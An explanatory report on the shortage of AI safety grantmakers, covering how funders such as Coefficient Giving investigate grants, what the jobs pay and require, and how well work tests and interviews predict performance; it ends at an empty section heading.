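# Recruiting AI safety grantmakers and the cost of taking them from research

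## What AI safety grantmakers do and how few there are

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, partly through technical research on making them behave as intended and partly through policy work. Donations fund much of the field. Grants pay for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, and for most of the organizations that advertise on its job board, according to its *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Grantmakers investigate possible grants and recommend which ones to make. Foundations often call them program officers or program associates.

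The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. It also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put its expected giving across all causes at $2 billion for 2026. The other funders are much smaller or newer to the field:

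- Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs an AI program of its own.
- The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications all year round, for AI safety and for other work on the long-run future.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund engages outside recommenders for a short period to advise on its grants.
- Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures ran a joint call for proposals in autumn 2026, worth about $10 million, on what countries other than the US and China can do about AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* promised applicants a final decision within eight weeks.
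- The Future of Life Foundation makes grants in several parts of AI safety.
- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in the company OpenAI, has made "AI resilience" one of its main areas.
- Lightcone Commons is a new platform on which donors can defer to evaluators with a track record and split the cost of a grant with one another.

### From first conversation to payment

In late 2024 Jason Gross asked Coefficient Giving for $10,000 to pay for computing time for an experiment. Jake Mendel, who had just joined its technical AI safety team, talked with him several times and urged him to plan something bigger. The talks led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal to try to found an organization in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. They founded Theorem, a startup that went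 on to raise money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort at the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking*, reports that the two founders think they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Mendel was recruiting colleagues when he told the story, and a high valuation is evidence of what investors think, which may not track safety. Still, the case suggests that grantmakers can influence how ambitious a project is as well as decide whether to fund it.

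The formal route for such a request has five stages, which the funder sets out in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*.

A grant investigation begins with a conversation, and the investigator then decides whether the idea deserves more time. If it does, the investigator writes a short note to a manager or another senior colleague, mainly to learn early whether that person shares the interest and what they would want to know. Some teams skip the note, for instance when the applicant has sent a full proposal through an open call, or when a renewal is not much larger than the previous grant. The investigator must also tell the approvers at this point about any conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving may then bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the case.

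The main investigation typically lasts one to three months and takes around 20 hours of the applicant's time. The grantmaker is deciding whether to fund the project and how much to give, so the questions include what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes. Complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months.

If the case still looks strong, the investigator writes a longer version and submits it for approval. Since this year's changes, a typical grant needs only one approver. Approvers usually decide within a week or two, and in practice this is the decision that determines whether a grant is made. More than 99.5% of the grants that passed this stage have been paid, and most of the exceptions happened because the applicant asked to cancel or postpone.

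The remaining steps are legal and administrative. Coefficient Giving's main company generally recommends grants to a sister entity or to an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does its own due diligence and sends the money. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and for US nonprofits other than universities, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for universities abroad. After payment, the investigator checks in, commonly every six months, and decides near the end of the grant whether to investigate a renewal.

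Those durations are typical, but they may already be out of date for AI, since Coefficient Giving shortened its AI investigations during 2026. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

### Passive and active grantmaking

Gross came to Coefficient Giving with a request. People in the field call handling such requests passive grantmaking, which means evaluating and reshaping the proposals that applicants send in. Grantmakers evaluate both the project and the person. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026), a forum post, suggests asking how competent the applicant is, what their references look like and how strongly past colleagues endorse them. The reshaping can be substantial. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's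 AI governance and policy team, has written that outsiders wrongly imagine a choice between yes and no. A grantmaker can ask for a budget that enlarges one line of work and shrinks another, tie the second half of the money to milestones, or suggest a hire that the applicant had not considered.

In active grantmaking, the grantmaker starts without an applicant, identifies a project that should exist, finds someone to lead it and funds it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, lists some projects the funder wanted but had received no good applications for. They include a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialized outside auditors, and technology for verifying that the parties to an AI agreement are keeping to it.

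According to the same post, this kind of work takes far more staff time per dollar than either incoming proposals or renewals. The post gives no hours, but the difference is probably because an active investigation starts with only a suspicion that something is missing, while a passive one starts with a team, a plan and a budget, and a renewal also has a record of past work. Before the usual grant investigation, the grantmaker has to check that nobody is already filling the gap, weigh it against other gaps, sketch an organization that would fill it, look for a founder and persuade that person to leave whatever they are doing. Some searches will presumably end without a founder, and the time spent on those will lead to no grant.

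Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for active work, though its recruiters wrote that they would rather have had enough people to do both. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people who want to start ambitious AI safety organizations, so that at least some founders would come forward without a headhunter.

In practice, the two kinds of work overlap. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a placement with Mendel at a training program for safety researchers, classes drafting part of a request for proposals as passive work. Yet this drafting usually involves a long literature review and many conversations with experts. Mendel counts writing such requests among the ways he elicits proposals that would not otherwise arrive, and he spends most of his time on eliciting. The Theorem grant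 began as passive work but stopped being passive around the time of the first call.

A good part of a grantmaker's job doesn't involve making grants. Hazell guesses that such work took a third of his time, though he says the split may be very different for other grantmakers. He advised grantees on strategy and hiring, introduced people who might work together, and wrote memos on whole areas of funding for his organization's leaders. Grantmakers also hire and train other grantmakers and talk to other donors. Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give, so an analysis by one of its staff can influence how those funders give their money.

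### Counting the grantmakers

Hazell also produced the most often cited estimate of the profession's size. In March 2026 he estimated that the work of investigating and recommending AI safety grants occupied 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide, or 70 to 90 if program leaders, advisers and people in related roles are included. He said the estimate took him 20 minutes and that he had low confidence in it. The known sizes of individual teams are consistent with it. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators and Longview had six AI grantmakers.

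Funding has grown much faster than funders could plausibly have hired grantmakers. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (bringing new people and organizations into the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its September announcement, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

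Its technical AI safety team accounts for only part of those sums, and the team's smaller figures are often cited alongside them. The team made $40 million in grants in 2024. Mendel gave the 2025 figure as over $140 million, while the job advertisement from the same month, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, listed over $130 million.

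Dividing money by people gives the following:

| Money | People | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI total, 2025: $351 million | 30–60, all funders | $6–12 million |
| The same total, expected for 2026: $1 billion | 30–60, all funders | $17–33 million |
| The same total, expected for 2026: $1 billion | 70–90, wider definition | $11–14 million |
| Its technical team alone, 2025: $140 million | 3 investigators | $47 million |

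The first three rows compare one funder's money with every funder's staff, because nobody has published a reliable total for the field. This mismatch makes the figures too low. The last row compares the largest funder's money with its own technical staff, and is the best single indication of how thinly that staff had been spread.

That row is an average, and a few huge grants account for much of the money. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. More than $70 million is going to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. If all three count toward 2026, they make up nearly 30% of the billion. The Redwood money covers two years and the Epoch money three, so the money committed in a year is not all spent that year. Two grantmakers shared the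 recommendation for each of those two grants. A $70 million renewal surely takes more work than a $1 million grant to a pair of founders, but it is unlikely to take seventy times as much. Most grantmakers probably handle much less than the average, and a few handle far more.

Dollars are also a poor guide to importance. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, now one of the main routes into AI safety research. A grant of that size would be barely noticeable in the table. The division also doesn't show how much of the money would have moved anyway, under another investigator or a few months later. According to the May recruiting post, a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. That is believable as a description of the sums the person would handle, but it leaves open how much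 of that money would have moved without them.

Mendel reports that the technical team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that a shortage of staff, rather than of money or ideas, limits grantmaking, because the extra grants should have been worse if good projects had been running out. However, the team judged the impact itself, and it was too early for results from most of the new grants. Coefficient Giving still named staff time as its main constraint in September 2026.

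### The money expected from Anthropic

Funders expect the gap to widen because of donations linked to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. About half of its staff take part in a program in which the company matches donated shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The company has also put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

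Until recently, all of this was paper wealth. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering at $83 a share that raised about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) calculates that at the November 23 closing price of $87.64, the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth about $144 billion. The founders' pledges add $112 billion at the offering price.

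Very little of this money is available yet. Most shareholders are barred from selling for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, and the founders for up to a year. Employees can put shares in donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts later, but no rule requires those accounts to pay out in any given year. The founders' promises are not legally binding, and the company describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

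No one knows how much money will go to AI safety. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) shows that charities for global health and animal welfare are seeking money from the same donors, and the founders have not settled on recipients. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring. The share price could also collapse. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose some 80% of their value within two years. Chen also suspects that the wealth of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, depends heavily on AI. If so, a collapse would deprive the field of part of its present income as well as the windfall.

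Coefficient Giving is nevertheless expanding before the money arrives. It argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. Funders need time to build up their own staff too. To be useful when the first large blocks of employee shares become available, a grantmaker has to be in the job by spring 2027.

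## Finding candidates with technical and strategic judgment

Expertise in a field helps grantmakers judge a project much more than it helps them judge the people who would run it, according to 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. A security engineer may be able to tell whether a plan for protecting AI systems makes sense without knowing whether its author could manage ten people. 80,000 Hours suggests looking for candidates who have hired staff who then did well, or introduced collaborators who went on to work well together. Some of this judgment depends on the setting. For example, grantmakers often remark that an applicant wouldn't "come across well on Capitol Hill".

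Active grantmaking also requires strategic judgment, the ability to notice what the field lacks. Sophie Kim, in *What's wrong with grantmaking*, calls people with this ability field strategists and thinks they are hard to find. They have usually spent a long time thinking about AI safety, so they tend to hold important jobs already and rarely want to leave them. Grantmakers also need to like working on a wide range of subjects. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, warns that anyone who wants to spend six months on a single research question will probably dislike the work. For his own grants, he had to learn quickly about European hiring, US tort law and how AI companies monitor their deployed models. When the experts they consult on such subjects disagree, grantmakers need to know enough to decide whom to believe.

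### What the advertised jobs require

In its November 2025 hiring round for the technical team, Coefficient Giving wanted people who could assess a research proposal for feasibility, novelty and likely contribution to its area. It preferred applicants who had published safety research, especially for the senior posts, but did not require it. The emphasis on technical ability makes sense because the funder expects to rely on its grantmakers' own views about individual grants, and often about entire research agendas.

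Coefficient Giving described the round's three levels mainly by years of relevant experience. It counted any period in which a candidate spent a significant fraction of their time thinking, talking or reading about technical AI safety, such as a research master's degree on alignment or a mentorship program.

The spring 2026 round was for five teams working on global catastrophic risks (GCR), which include biological threats as well as AI. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* states that applicants did not need technical expertise, such as the ability to replicate a technical paper. In announcing the round, Coefficient Giving made the slightly weaker claim that most of the roles needed no deep technical expertise. It said it mainly wanted generalist judgment, research skills and the ability to learn complex subjects quickly. Levels depended on responsibility rather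 than years of experience. A Senior Program Associate investigates grants, while a Program Officer owns a significant part of a team's strategy.

This difference probably reflects the work more than a drop in the funder's standards within six months, because the technical team was not among the five that were hiring in spring. The spring round also had specialist posts with strict requirements of another kind. The China specialist had to be fluent in Mandarin, and one of the profiles for US policy was a campaign strategist who had run or funded issue advocacy.

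Other funders also want technical people. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* role is for a founding grantmaker with at least three years of experience in AI safety, ideally including hands-on research.

### Pay

Coefficient Giving raised starting pay between the two rounds by about a fifth at the bottom of each band and about a tenth at the top.

| Level | AI safety experience, technical round | Pay, technical round | Pay, spring 2026 round |
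|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Program Associate | 0.5–2 years | $126,000–171,000 | $152,000–189,000 |
| Associate Program Officer | 2–4 years, or 0.5–2 plus at least 3 in other work | $172,000–234,000 | $205,000–254,000 |
| Program Officer | level not offered | – | $225,000–280,000 |
| Senior Program Officer | 5 or more years, or at least 2 plus 6 in other work | $212,000–287,000 | $257,000–320,000 |

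These figures include a retirement contribution of 15%, up to a cap. Candidates in the technical round could expect the top of the range if they lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and had a strong background in AI research.

AI companies pay their safety researchers considerably more. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 plus equity. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* lists $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity, although another alignment post at OpenAI starts at $295,000. A senior grantmaker at the top of the technical round's band would earn about $63,000 less than the bottom of Anthropic's range, excluding equity.

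Odder still, OpenAI's own foundation wants three years of safety experience and offers a base salary of $220,000 to $300,000, while the company will hire a strong machine-learning researcher with no safety experience for at least $380,000.

Pay is probably not the only obstacle. Coefficient Giving says it could pay exceptional candidates materially more than the listed ranges, and a researcher at a university or a small nonprofit may well get a raise by moving. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel writes that few suitable people apply because the team wants people who could succeed in research and most of them don't want to leave it, and he doesn't mention money as a reason.

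### Where grantmakers have come from

Coefficient Giving's staff profiles show that it has hired safety researchers. Jake Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, until he joined in November 2024. Matt MacDermott came to the technical team in January 2026 from LawZero, a nonprofit safety lab. Such researchers can judge work that their colleagues can't. Replying to Mendel's post, another grantmaker on the team wrote that without him its grants in theory and in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) would have been fewer and less impactful. According to this colleague, Mendel attracted better proposals by writing better descriptions of the research the team wanted, and he evaluated proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them. The colleague was helping to recruit, but the account is specific enough to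 be believable.

Research ability is not enough, though. Mendel says researchers who look very good on paper occasionally turn out to have disqualifying weaknesses in skills that matter less in research. He doesn't list the skills, but judgment about people seems a likely one. Coefficient Giving partly works around this by pairing a generalist with a specialist on large grants. The generalist checks things like whether the organization has a healthy board, while the specialist concentrates on the research agenda.

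Even the technical team employs people who did not come from AI safety research. Peter Favaloro, who leads it, studied the economics of public goods and worked at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Erin Robertson joined in May 2026 after founding Arcadia Impact, a charity that brings people into AI safety, and growing it from two employees to more than 20. A list of publications would not provide such direct evidence that she can build an organization.

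Other teams have drawn on a wider range of careers. Alex Lawsen taught mathematics and physics at a London sixth-form college and then gave career advice at 80,000 Hours. Ben Goldhaber incubated organizations at the Future of Life Foundation. Ed Williams was a consultant at Boston Consulting Group and worked on data center policy in the UK civil service. Abbey Chaver was a product manager in the technology industry. Chaver, one of three grantmakers interviewed for Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), had assumed that grantmaking was mostly evaluation and did not consider evaluation a personal strength. Chaver's first project was to list the kinds of security research that AI most needs, estimate how many people were working on each and look for the largest gaps.

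When two experts disagree about a technical question, generalists may be unable to judge for themselves who is right. Most of these hires also had some connection to the field already. Robertson, Goldhaber and Lawsen worked in AI safety or close to it, and Chaver met a future manager at a conference. A management consultant who had never engaged with the subject would be a much riskier hire than these cases suggest.

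Policy staff know how legislation moves and which messengers politicians trust. Zachary Atran, who had advised Congressman Ted Lieu, joined Coefficient Giving in March 2026 as a policy adviser, not a grantmaker. The funder began recruiting for a separate US policy team that summer. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* required depth in only one of three areas: technical understanding, finding founders for policy organizations, or building political coalitions. A former congressional aide who couldn't evaluate a claim about AI capabilities could therefore work with a colleague who could. Candidates for all the posts must be willing to work in person in Washington.

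Foundations in other fields employ people who already know how to check references, read a budget and turn applicants down. Samantha Wright funded climate communications at the Waverley Street Foundation before joining Coefficient Giving in June 2026 to lead its grants for strategic communications. She changed causes but kept her specialty, which may be the easiest way to make such a move. 80,000 Hours thinks a grantmaker from a major foundation could be a strong candidate without a formal background in AI safety, provided they learn the basics. It also recommends experience in startup investing or at government funders such as DARPA and the National Institutes of Health. These newcomers would lack contacts among safety researchers and settled views about which risks matter most. It is hard to tell from one recent hire how long they would take to acquire them.

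Peter Slattery, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, proposed headhunting superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. He offered the idea as an intuition and gave no example of anyone who had made the move. Forecasters do have a scored record of judgments made under uncertainty, which is rare among candidates. But they usually answer questions that someone else has defined and that will have a clear answer by a known date, whereas grantmakers have to work out which questions to ask, wait years for ambiguous results and persuade people to leave their jobs. A forecasting record therefore seems a better reason to interview someone than to hire them.

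Some hires had very little work experience. Aidan Ewart was an undergraduate at the University of Bristol and a research fellow at Anthropic before joining the technical team in January 2026 as a Senior Program Associate. People argued publicly about how typical such a route could be.

### How senior a grantmaker has to be

In April 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked Hazell why funders didn't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for charities. Hazell answered that Coefficient Giving had little trouble getting such people to apply. He wrote that it was harder to find "relatively senior" people focused on AI safety, with perhaps six or more years of work experience, who could manage others, set strategy and build teams.

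A month later Alexander brought up the reply in a comment on the recruiting post by Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the AI governance and policy team. Alexander took Hazell to mean that grantmakers had to be senior. If so, he argued, the shortage was no longer surprising, and the advertisements should mention the requirement. Otherwise thousands of capable people would put effort into applications that had no chance. He added that this was the main reason he had stopped urging friends to answer appeals like this one.

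Muehlhauser did not fully agree with Hazell's comment. He replied that senior and specialist roles more or less require several years of work experience, but that generalist roles often suit people straight out of university or in graduate school. He named four members of his team who fitted that description when he hired them: Trevor, Nick, Catherine and Julian Hazell himself. Within 18 months, all four had moved large sums and contributed to the team's strategy. Muehlhauser said that the supply of experienced managers limited how many more people like them the team could hire. Hazell then explained that he had not meant that every grantmaker must be senior. He thought that senior people were the tighter constraint, and that many bright applicants lacked other traits the job requires.

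Hazell's original comment was about people who can manage and build teams, which supports his explanation. Coefficient Giving's published requirements also fit Muehlhauser's account. Six months of relevant experience could be enough for the lowest level in the technical round, and one governance post that November was open to people earlier in their careers. But a specialist post in AI companies' safety frameworks required at least three years of experience for a Program Officer and generally five for a Senior Program Officer. Alexander was wrong about a general rule, but he was right that people reading a broad appeal for grantmakers could not tell which of these jobs they were being urged to consider.

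In September 2026 another commenter, Jenna Parr, pointed out that the people on Muehlhauser's list had all gone to Harvard or Oxford, and that fresh graduates elsewhere would want to know this before judging their own chances. Ewart, whose degree is from Bristol, is a single counterexample from a different team, and also had the Anthropic fellowship. The description "straight from university" can also mislead. Trevor Levin told the interviewers for Coefficient Giving that he had worked in policy at a nonprofit housing developer, started a joint degree in law and public policy, then paused it to spend a year on AI safety outreach at universities. Hazell fits the description more closely. He came from graduate school, took the only AI safety job open to him and needed to pay the rent.

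The examples suggest that prior involvement in AI safety matters more than years of work experience. In general feedback to unsuccessful applicants in the spring round, which one of them posted under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving likewise said that the candidates who stood out had meaningful earlier exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a neighboring field. A student at a university with an active AI safety group can get that exposure easily, while a mid-career professional may find it harder.

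### Whether grantmakers understand the hardest problems

Some critics doubt that current grantmakers have the right knowledge. One of them, who had three calls with Coefficient Giving after publishing a critical post, wrote in a comment on Mendel's post that they had come to believe the organization could fund work on the hard parts of alignment. They thought it mostly didn't because most of its grantmakers lacked detailed technical models of those problems. The "hard parts" are usually the problems that people expect to become serious only in AI systems much more capable than humans, so researchers may learn little about them from experiments on current models. The commenter thought a few grantmakers, including Mendel, did understand a fair amount about these problems.

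The commenter attributed grantmakers' missing knowledge partly to organizational inertia and partly to the conditions under which funders and researchers talk. Most people who talk to grantmakers want money for a particular project, so grantmakers find it hard to treat the conversation as a neutral lesson. Many researchers who understand the hard problems also struggle to describe mainstream experimental work in terms its supporters would accept, so grantmakers have little reason to trust them. The commenter thought a single grantmaker with this knowledge and the patience to explain it would more than double the amount of well-directed money.

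Coefficient Giving's staff concede part of this complaint. If the funder made fewer interpretability and theory grants before it hired someone who knew those areas, it is probably missing good grants in other areas that nobody on the team knows well. People disagree about which areas those are. No accepted test shows who understands the hard parts of alignment, and the researchers most confident that they do would judge candidates partly by whether the candidates agree with them. A hiring manager could still act on the complaint by asking applicants to explain the strongest case for a research agenda they reject, which would select for understanding without requiring a particular conclusion.

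### The case for independent grantmakers

Because funding is so concentrated, Kim wants more grantmakers who work outside the main funder, Coefficient Giving, and disagree with it about what matters. By an estimate that 80,000 Hours cites, Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety through 2024, so projects it overlooks can easily go unfunded. The large funders are broadly concerned about people losing control of advanced AI. A grantmaker more worried about a small group using AI to seize political power, or convinced that public opinion is the main obstacle, would choose very different projects.

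Independence would also make it legally and politically possible to fund more kinds of work. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it cannot pay for political campaigns and faces tight limits on lobbying. It has also chosen to stop funding some areas, including many right-leaning think tanks and work on whether digital minds could be sentient. An individual donor advised by someone outside Coefficient Giving could fund any of these. Kim notes that Coefficient Giving has called for more independent funders and has estimated that the opportunities it passes to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

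That estimate is better evidence for the value of independent money than for the value of independent judgment, because Coefficient Giving's own staff picked the opportunities. Judging alone also has risks. A project that looks neglected may have been turned down by several funders who knew something against it, a danger that 80,000 Hours calls adverse selection. Similarly, Muehlhauser said he had specific information that made him pessimistic about some recipients of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grants. A commenter, Larks, replied that Coefficient Giving could share more of what it knows with the fund. That would reduce the risk of uninformed grants, but it wouldn't help if the large funders are all making the same mistake about strategy.

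Kim has a stake in the argument as a co-founder of Counterfactual Capital, a new initiative to advise donors. But Kim recommends independence only for people who have enough of a track record to attract donors and have projects in mind that an institution could not fund. People whose ideas fall within an existing funder's scope would probably achieve more by joining that funder and influencing its agenda. Kim expects people early in their careers to lack the judgment to set their own agenda, though they can still investigate neglected areas and look for founders.

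## Testing candidates before hiring them

Few applicants for grantmaking jobs have made a grant, so a funder usually can't check how their past grants turned out. Instead, Coefficient Giving relies mainly on work tests, which are timed, usually paid exercises that resemble the job.

### From application form to offer

In the technical AI safety round of November 2025, candidates had until November 24 to upload a résumé and answer questions on a form. One application covered all three levels of seniority. A form like this shows roughly who knows the field, and it costs the funder little because candidates fill it in on their own time. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), staff read every application themselves, partly to avoid rejecting anyone because their résumé lacks a keyword.

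Candidates who got through could expect a paid work test in mid-December, with a deadline in early or mid-January. Coefficient Giving estimated the test would take six to eight hours. Its tests are often small versions of real tasks. For example, an applicant for a research job might read a set of documents and use them to build a cost-effectiveness model. Staff grade most tests without knowing who took them.

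Most employers interview candidates before giving them a long test. In an earlier interview also titled *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team*, Hunt (2021), then the recruiting manager, explained why the funder tests candidates first. Impressive résumés had been surprisingly poor predictors of test results. Hunt had also mostly stopped asking for cover letters, because they were hard to anonymize. Early tests checked basic abilities such as writing, and later ones left more room for judgment and creativity. The team generally set the passing standard in advance. Some candidates withdrew after finding a test boring, which Hunt thought was a good outcome for both sides.

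The tests take a lot of time and money to run. Grading a full round can take a week, and staff also have to write and try out the tests. Hunt's team paid people to take new tests before any candidate saw them, and sometimes went through several versions in a year.

Coefficient Giving planned interviews, which it regards as a complement to the tests, for late January and early February. An interview can presumably show things that an anonymous document can't, such as how a candidate reacts to disagreement, but it takes several future colleagues' time. Reference checks normally follow, and are the funder's main chance to hear from people who have worked with the candidate for years. The funder hoped to make offers in February, about three months after the deadline.

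Candidates spend most of those three months waiting, and some will accept other jobs. Hunt thought it was generally better to lose someone who might have been a good fit than to hire without the right information. Phil Zealley, who leads recruiting now, makes a similar argument but is also trying to combine stages. The funder asks unsuccessful candidates to wait about a year before reapplying for the same role, though they can apply for a different one at any time.

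### What helped candidates stand out in 2026

More than 1,500 people applied in the spring 2026 round, which used a single process for all five teams. Coefficient Giving gave unsuccessful applicants general feedback in a rejection letter. The only source for that letter is the pseudonymous comment under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

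Candidates who stood out had earlier exposure to the field and a specific, well-grounded reason for thinking the work important. In their project proposals, they identified opportunities that were plausibly important, neglected and tractable (more effort would make a difference). They also did well on a short assignment that required calibrated reasoning, or being only as confident as the evidence justifies. The graders wanted candidates to be comfortable with expected value and trade-offs, and to write clearly and densely.

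The letter went to people who failed at an early stage, so it explains who advanced, not who was eventually hired. The proposals seem the most useful part of the process, because they come closest to active grantmaking. However, all three criteria favor people who already think and write like the funder's staff. Someone who has spent two years in AI safety groups will know which problems others consider neglected, and will probably be used to attaching probabilities to claims. A public health official might weigh evidence just as carefully without ever having assigned a probability to a belief. The funder had run into this problem years earlier.

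### The 2018 round

In February 2018 the funder advertised for generalist research analysts. They would do work such as evaluating past grants and examining the reasoning behind its choice of causes, so the job overlapped with grantmaking but was not the same. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and finally a three-month trial in person, with a salary and health insurance. Muehlhauser, in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, did not give the total number of applicants, but he did give these figures:

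- More than 100 applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the mission.
- He singled out the 58 who did best on the work tests for a closer look at where they had come from.
- The funder invited 17 people to the trial.
- Twelve took part, starting in September.
- Five got jobs. Four had done the trial, and the fifth had done so well on the tests that the funder hired them without one.

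The trial alone used three years of paid working time, and people who received no offer also got three months of severance. Yet the funder usually couldn't tell who would fit until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted that it could judge fit well much sooner than four to six weeks. These candidates had already passed three tests and an interview, which is roughly the point at which an employer that doesn't run a trial has to decide whom to hire.

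Part of the difficulty was that much of the work was new to the funder, so it had no finished examples to show trialists, and they were unsure how it would judge them. The funder has now been investigating AI grants for more than a decade and should be able to define good work much more clearly.

The funder borrowed some of its work tests from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. These tests seemed fair and informative but did not closely resemble the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was more relevant, but Muehlhauser thought it may have given too much credit for familiarity with particular ideas.

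Of the 58 best performers, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in the funder's existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach. The networks could have contained the best candidates, or the tests could have favored people who already knew the ideas common in those networks, but the figures aren't enough to tell which.

Muehlhauser mainly concluded that the talent pool was strong but the funder's ability to assess and use it was weak. He suspected that several people the funder had not hired could excel there later. The funder also learned that the trial was more stressful than it had realized and did not expect to run another on that scale soon.

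### How well tests and interviews predict performance

Industrial psychologists have compared selection methods for decades, usually by correlating candidates' scores with later ratings of their work. A correlation of 0 means the score has no predictive value, and 1 means it predicts the ratings perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the accumulated studies in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and found that most methods predict performance less well than psychologists had believed.

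The table compares the newer estimates with the standard ones that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. The last column converts the newer correlations into the chance that a candidate who scores above average will also perform above average, assuming that scores and performance are normally distributed. That chance would be 50% if scores were unrelated to performance.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that a high scorer performs above average |
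|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The researchers call a work test a "work sample." In a structured interview, the interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions and score the answers in the same way.

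The estimates fell mainly because researchers disputed a statistical correction. Job performance can be measured only among people who got the job. If the employer chose them by their test scores, those scores will all be fairly high, and this narrow range makes the test look less predictive than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. But about 80% of the studies were of existing employees, whom the employer had usually selected in some other way. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that scores in such studies usually vary almost as much as among applicants, so the customary correction was far too large.

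Oh, Mendoza and Le objected that existing employees can also have a narrow range of scores, for instance if the employer chose them by a closely related test. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, agreed that this could happen but thought it uncommon, because different selection methods rarely correlate strongly enough to cause it. If the critics are right, the true values are closer to the 1998 column.

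Estimates also vary widely around these averages. The middle 80% of estimates for structured interviews runs from 0.18 to 0.66, so a badly designed one may be little better than a chat. Work samples have a lower average but vary less, with a lower limit of 0.21. A cautious employer could reasonably use both. Combining methods generally helps, and Sackett and colleagues calculate that six common methods together, not including work samples, would reach 0.61.

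It is doubtful how much of this applies to grantmakers. The studies mostly measure performance by supervisors' ratings, as Sackett and colleagues acknowledge. A grantmaker's supervisor can soon judge whether the memos are clear and the investigations prompt, but may have to wait years to learn whether the grants did any good, because nobody knows when an open call closes which side project will become the next MATS. If the same manager also designed the work test, a strong correlation between test scores and ratings could mean only that the manager likes the same kind of reasoning in the test and on the job. A six-hour written exercise also can't test whether a candidate can persuade a founder to leave a good job.

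### Why a good test still passes many unsuitable people

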